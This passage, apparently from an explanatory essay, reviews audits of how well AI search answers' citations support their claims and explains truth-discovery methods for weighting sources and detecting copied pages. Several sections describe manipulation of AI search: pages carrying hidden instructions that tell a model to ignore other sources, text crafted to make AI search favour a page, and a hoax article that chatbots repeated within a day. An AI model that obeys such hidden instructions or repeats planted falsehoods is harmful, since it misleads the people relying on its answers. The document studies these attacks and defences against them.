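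The judging model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 test cases. If the cited page supported the claim in half of the cases, and the model made errors equally often in each direction, the model and humans would agree on about 81% of cases.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did much better in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. They contradicted 2.7%, conflicted with each other on 1.4% and didn't address 7.0%.

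This rate is higher partly because Xu and colleagues checked each claim against the full text of all the pages that the overview cited, typically about eight, so a misplaced citation did not lower the rate. Misplaced citations seem to be common. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of claims are supported by a page cited elsewhere in the same answer, and that others are supported only by search results that the model never cited. The questions, about half of them on sport, came from Google's trending searches and were probably also easier than the research and debate questions used in the other two audits.

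Human checkers reviewed 100 verdicts from Xu and colleagues' program and agreed with 98. Claims that the program called clearly supported made up 85% of all claims but only 20 of the 100 reviewed, so the check could have missed an error rate of a few per cent among them. On the other hand, the researchers left out pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social media, and some of the claims that seemed to lack support may have come from those pages.

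How partial support is counted can matter even more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,649 citations to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in another 46.7%, so the success rate is 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support also counts.

| Audit | What the checker compared | Support |
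|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A claim with all the pages cited in the answer | 89% |
| *OpenBioRQ*, counting partial support | A claim with one cited paper | 84% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | A statement with one cited page | 31–79% |
| Onweller and colleagues, leading models | A sentence with one cited page | 39–77% |
| *OpenBioRQ*, full support only | A claim with one cited paper | 37% |

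Support rates are also lower when a study counts whole answers instead of single claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of medical questions by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. But for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. If an answer has seven statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, all seven will be supported about 48% of the time.

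Finally, researchers may not test the same system that the public uses. They often reach models through an interface meant for developers, which can search differently from the consumer product. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, found that 19.8% of answers from developer interfaces had no citations, compared with 7.3% of answers from consumer products. Through the developer interface, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only half of the questions and cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone.

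### When two automatic checkers disagree

Two checkers can give very different results for the same claims and sources. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises discussions on Reddit. They took 2,000 claims from its answers and looked for support in the comments it quoted, other comments it listed as sources, and the most similar comments it had retrieved but not shown. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims against texts, found no support for 28.8% of the claims, while GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%.

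Both checkers flagged the same 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. These figures don't set firm limits on the true rate, because both checkers can make the same mistake, just as two models in a panel can.

A checker's error rates show how far its count may be from the truth. Suppose it catches a share s of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share f of the supported ones. If a share u of all claims is really unsupported, it flags

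su + f(1 − u).

A checker's balanced accuracy is not enough to correct its results, because it averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy is 77.4% on a standard test, and it flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported. If both of its success rates are 77.4%, it wrongly flags 22.6% of supported claims, and only about 11% of all the claims lack support, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's count. If it instead catches 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15% of supported ones, its balanced accuracy is about the same, but 25% of the claims lack support.

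Comparisons between topics or between models may be more reliable than absolute rates. Both checkers flagged the largest share of claims in answers about finance, though one flagged 37.5% and the other 13.5%. In the biomedical audit, two judging models differed on how many citations pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim at all (15.9% and 10.6%), but they ranked the three models in the same order.

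### News answers marked by journalists

Human experts avoid some of these problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer.

According to DW's summary of the study, 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and major accuracy errors in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

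The sourcing figure isn't directly comparable with the audits above because it counts whole answers and includes missing attributions as well as wrong ones. But it shows that citation problems aren't just an artifact of automatic checking.

DW reports that an earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of the answers. The EBU says the assistants have improved since then, but warns that the results from many broadcasters can't be compared directly with the BBC study.

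### Whether readers open the sources

A citation that doesn't support its claim does less harm if readers check it, but most don't seem to. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may also overstate how often they check. In a survey of researchers that Rao and colleagues cite, 87% said they always verify citations written by AI, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

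Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, with no gain in how satisfied users said they were. This suggests that many people stop at the summary, although the 38% figure doesn't cover clicks on the citations themselves.

Readers may instead judge a citation by the name of its source. Reeves's *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026) describes a survey linking trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. A respected name is a reason to trust what the page says, but not to assume that the page contains the claim. In Xu and colleagues' audit, a source's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim.

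Checking a few citations can be worthwhile. If 11% of claims lack support, as in the AI Overviews, checking the sources for five claims reveals at least one problem about 44% of the time. At GPT-5.4's rate in Onweller and colleagues' test, checking two does so about 77% of the time. Both figures assume that problems are spread evenly across answers, but some answers are probably much worse than others.

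Reading a model's explanation may not be a good substitute for checking the cited pages. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be chance, but the explanations clearly gave the students no large advantage in spotting errors.

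## When the sources are wrong or copy each other

A page can support a claim and still be wrong. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava compared online bookshops' lists of authors with the names on the covers of 100 books. On average, the 46 shops gave the correct list 54% of the time, with a missing author or wrong order counted as an error. A claim copied from one of these listings would be fully supported by its source, but would be right only slightly more than half the time.

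Checking more pages helps only if they don't all repeat the same mistake. Database researchers studied this problem, which they call truth discovery, long before chatbots began citing websites.

### Estimating truth and accuracy together

Anyone who knew how accurate each website was could give the better ones more weight. Anyone who knew which claims were true could measure each website's accuracy. Truth-discovery methods start with neither and estimate both in a loop:

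1. Assume that every source is equally accurate, for example right 80% of the time.
2. Use those accuracies to estimate how probable each answer to each question is.
3. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2007, was an early method of this kind. According to Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, it calculated an answer's probability as the chance that at least one of the sources giving it was right, and ignored the sources that disagreed. If three sources are each right 60% of the time, their shared answer gets a probability of 93.6% (1 − 0.4³). If three equally accurate sources give the opposite answer, it also gets 93.6%, although only one of the two can be true. TruthFinder included a correction for this overconfidence, but one version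 of it still estimated the bookshops' average accuracy at 91%, when it was actually 54%.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava compare competing answers by weighting each source according to its accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, a source gets the same weight as an equally accurate model in the weighted votes described earlier. A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The table shows what happens when less accurate sources contradict the 90% source.

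| Sources on the other side | Their total weight | Chance that the 90% source is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources at 60% | 1.22 | 73% |
| Six independent sources at 60% | 2.43 | 44% |
| Six copies of one page at 60% | 0.41 | 86% |

Six independent sources narrowly outweigh the better one, but six copies count as one page and lose clearly.

When a question has n possible wrong answers, a source that is right with probability A gets a weight of ln(nA/(1 − A)). With ten wrong answers, a source at 90% gets a weight of 4.50 and a source at 60% gets 2.71, so two independent sources at 60% that agree outweigh one at 90%. As Whately argued about witnesses, independent sources are unlikely to give the same wrong answer when many are possible.

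### Recognising copies

Websites often copy data without attribution, so Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava look for shared mistakes to detect copying. Suppose every source is wrong on 20% of questions, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from another site. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of questions (0.2²/10), while a copier and its source do so on about 16%. A shared mistake is therefore about 40 times as likely if one site copied the other. A shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely, so it takes about 20 of them to give as much evidence of copying as one shared mistake.

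A popular misconception can produce the same pattern without any copying. One version of the method therefore treats a common error as weaker evidence of copying than a rare one.

In the paper's main example, five websites list where five database researchers work. Only the first is right about all five researchers. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, and the fifth added an error of its own.

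| Researcher | Correct employer | Sites that give it | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | 1, 3 and 4 | Berkeley (site 2), Microsoft (site 5) |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | 1 and 2 | University of Wisconsin (sites 3, 4 and 5) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | All five | None |
| Carey | UC Irvine | 1 | AT&T (site 2), BEA (sites 3, 4 and 5) |
| Halevy | Google | 1 and 2 | University of Washington (sites 3, 4 and 5) |

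A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Discounting the likely copies corrects Dewitt and Halevy but leaves the three answers for Carey tied at one vote each. Estimating each site's accuracy as well breaks the tie. After eleven rounds, the method estimates the sites' accuracies at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, almost exactly their true scores, and gets all five researchers right.

It is usually uncertain whether a source copied, so the method reduces the source's vote instead of removing it. Suppose three sources give the same answer, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. The first source counts as one vote, the second as 0.68 (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) and the third as 0.46 (0.68²), for a total of 2.14.

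On the bookshop data, which covered 877 shops, a majority vote found the right authors for 71 of the 100 test books. Estimating accuracy alone raised this to 79, detecting copies alone to 83, and doing both to 87. In a further check of 143 books on which the full method and the vote disagreed, the method was right on 119 and the vote on 15. These are large gains, although *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), a comparison of twelve truth-discovery methods, shows that testing on few known answers can bias the ranking of such methods.

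Being widely copied did not mean a shop was accurate. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most gave the right answer for 58% of the books.

Estimating sources' accuracy without checking for copies can make the results worse. Copies agree with each other, so an iterative method rates them as accurate and gives them more weight, which makes their shared errors look more probable. In simulations with many copiers, methods that estimated accuracy this way were less accurate than a plain majority vote.

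### Scoring websites by their facts

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied the loop to 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from the web. At this scale, the software's mistakes were a bigger problem than errors on the pages. In one example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs read the pages and together return "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times. The method therefore estimates each program's accuracy separately from each page's, so that an inaccurate program doesn't make an accurate page look unreliable. The same confusion can arise when a language model misreads a page it cites.

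The researchers scored about 119 million pages for accuracy. They checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is in the network of links. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The loop worked better when the researchers set each source's starting accuracy by comparing its facts with Freebase, a public database. The area under the precision–recall curve (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.44 to 0.69. Many of the test labels also came from Freebase, so the gain may overstate the benefit.

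The method did not detect copying, because existing techniques could not yet handle billions of pages. If many sites copied the same false fact, the method could have counted each copy as separate support.

### Filtering sources before writing an answer

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply a similar idea to chatbots that summarise search results. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, has five steps:

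1. Split the retrieved pages into two groups at random and have a model draft a summary of each group.
2. Break each draft into short claims.
3. Record whether each page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no position. Each page's score depends only on claims from the other group's draft, so a page can't choose the claims that decide its own score.
4. Score each page by how informative its positions are about those of the other pages.
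5. Drop the pages that score below a threshold and write a new summary from the rest.

The score is a form of peer prediction. For each pair of pages, it is the rate at which they agree about the same claim minus the rate at which one page's position on a claim matches the other's position on an unrelated claim. Suppose half the claims are true and two pages are right about all of them. They always agree about the same claim and match on half of the pairs of unrelated claims, so they score 0.5. Two pages that contradict every claim also always agree about the same claim, but they match on every pair of unrelated claims too, so they score zero.

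Jiang and colleagues tested this on more than 2,000 questions, each with seven pages. Four pages were faithful paraphrases of a reference text, one was short but correct, and two promoted the same wrong answer. One of those two also contained hidden instructions for the model to ignore the other pages. The table shows how often the final summary gave the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
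|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary told to use only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary rewritten from its majority-supported claims | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The ordinary summary did badly even though five of the seven pages were correct, so having mostly correct sources doesn't protect an answer if the model follows instructions hidden in one of them. The third method could only remove claims from the first summary, so it couldn't restore the right answer if that summary had left it out.

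The four faithful pages are all rewrites of one passage, so they are copies in the bookshop study's sense. The method rewarded their agreement, which helped because the passage was right. If it had been wrong, the pages would have agreed just as much. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicate pages first, but thorough removal would have left only one of these four.

The method also separated the pages less well in a small test on real websites. The test used 43 questions from the collection of conflicting search results that Rakshit and Flanigan also used, with hidden instructions added to one inaccurate page per question. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, a gain of about eight questions. The page with hidden instructions scored 0.021 on average, while the truthful pages averaged 0.049 to 0.065. But the other misleading page averaged 0.047, close to the lowest truthful average.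 The method seems better at catching pages with hidden instructions than pages that are simply wrong. A strong model also flagged about 23% of the collection's labels as doubtful, so the results are only a rough guide.

### What coordinated pages could do

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, a page gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. One assumption is that the pages' positions on a claim are independent of each other once the claim's truth is fixed, which rules out copying. Another is that the other pages are informative on average, meaning they support true claims more often than false ones.

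The formula for the expected score shows why the second assumption matters. For pages i and j, it is

2π(1 − π)αᵢαⱼηᵢηⱼ,

where π is the share of claims that are true, α is the share on which a page takes a position, and η is how much more often the page supports a true claim than a false one. For a page that is always right, η is 1. For a page that is always wrong, it is −1. Multiplying two values of −1 gives 1, so two pages that are wrong about everything score as well together as two perfect ones.

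Suppose five of seven pages give the same false account, two give the true one, and half of the claims come from each account. A pair of pages scores 0.5 if their accounts match and −0.5 if they differ. Averaged over its pairings with the other six pages, each false page scores 0.17 and each true page scores −0.33. The threshold in the main experiment was 0.06, so the filter would keep all five false pages and drop both true ones.

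The researchers tested a coordinated group of four pages, but these pages contradicted every claim instead of sharing a story. The method gave them scores near zero and answered 74.2% of questions correctly, compared with 9.5% for a version that scored pages by how often they agreed with the majority. This is good evidence that the method works against a group that contradicts everything, which the score is designed to catch, but not that it works against a group that shares a specific lie. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten pages agree and one disagrees, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the single page. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation.

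A more careful group could tell the truth about everything except one claim. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated several such groups against 25 ordinary sources, of which only five were independent. If the false sources simply copied each other, even 1,000 couldn't change a single fact, because their shared errors revealed the copying. If they copied only half of their answers and chose the rest at random, six were enough to change one. If they copied 80% from a leader that was right about everything else, four were enough, because a source gets more weight if it is accurate on other questions. Changing five facts at once took more than 700 sources of this last kind. These methods therefore defend better against sites that spread many falsehoods than against apparently reliable sites that share only one.

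### Which sources models prefer

A model that uses search doesn't normally run any of these calculations, so its answer depends on which pages the search returns and which of them it relies on. In *ClashEval*, a 2024 study that Jiang and colleagues summarise, leading models often adopted a wrong answer from a document even when they would have answered correctly without it. Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper in which Nestaas and colleagues wrote text that made commercial AI search systems favour a page regardless of its merit.

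Goyal and colleagues studied what Reddit Answers selects when there is no such attack. They asked it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with the rest of the discussions, 14.7 million comments in all. Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and those that replied directly to the original post. It was also more likely to use formal comments and those that told the reader what to do, and less likely to use personal experiences. When the same question produced different answers, it was mainly because the search had returned different discussions.

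These associations don't show that the system selects comments because they are formal, since formal comments may also be more useful. But neither prominence nor an instructive tone makes a comment true. A comment may be prominent partly because early votes brought it more readers and more votes, so a system that selects it for its prominence repeats the early voters' opinions.

### From one false page to several chatbots

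False stories spread between websites long before chatbots. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, a 2009 paper by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. A chatbot can now repeat a false story from a single page, even if no other website has copied it.

In early February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a test article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship" that doesn't exist, and included some real journalists with their permission. CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (2026) quotes Germain as saying that ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the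 story within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the chatbots' answers sometimes included a warning that the article might be a joke, and Germain then edited it.

The hoax was easy to pull off because there was probably no other ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists for a model to find. A false answer to a common question would have to compete with many other pages. But many serious questions, such as those about a small company or a new product, also have few sources. Experts warn that people are already using the trick on health, finance and consumer topics, according to UNB's *AI chatbots*, a page of news stories from Bangladesh.

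Germain published an account of the hoax, and other websites quoted it. On 25 February, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now described the original article as deliberately fake. The reader pasted Grok's answer into the comment. The story had gone from a web page to chatbots, then to news sites, to another chatbot and back to a web page, where other chatbots could find it.

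In this case the circle spread a correction, but it could just as easily spread an error if someone published a chatbot's false answer and another chatbot cited that page as evidence. The citation would look like a new source but add no evidence, just as a second copy of the morning paper, in Wittgenstein's example, can't confirm the first.

Pages written by AI make this more likely, because a model can produce a detailed false article in seconds. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write misleading pages with at least 15 invented details each, and a smaller Gemini model often accepted the false answer. In a 2023 study they cite, Pan and colleagues found that small amounts of AI-written misinformation made systems that search for evidence noticeably less accurate. It is hard to measure how often chatbots cite such pages, because publishers rarely disclose whether a model wrote a page.

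### Why models that search can agree on an error

Someone who asked ChatGPT, the Gemini app and AI Overviews about hot-dog-eating journalists would have seen three matching answers, all based on Germain's article. Two of the three are Google products, but using products from three companies wouldn't have helped if their searches had all returned that article. Separately trained models may have learned different mistakes, but this gives little protection when their answers all rely on the same page.

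Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question by searching. Each finds a page that is right 80% of the time and repeats its answer 95% of the time, so each model is right 77% of the time. The value of their agreement depends on whether they read the same page:

| | All three models agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each reads a different, independent page | 47% | 97% |
| All read the same page | 86% | 80% |

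The models agree much more often when they use the same page, but their agreement is then no more reliable than the page itself. Three different pages copied from one another would have the same effect.

The citations can help the asker tell these cases apart. If all the answers link to one page, the asker has only one source. If they link to several pages, an unusual detail that appears on all of them, such as a championship that no other source mentions, suggests that the pages share an origin.
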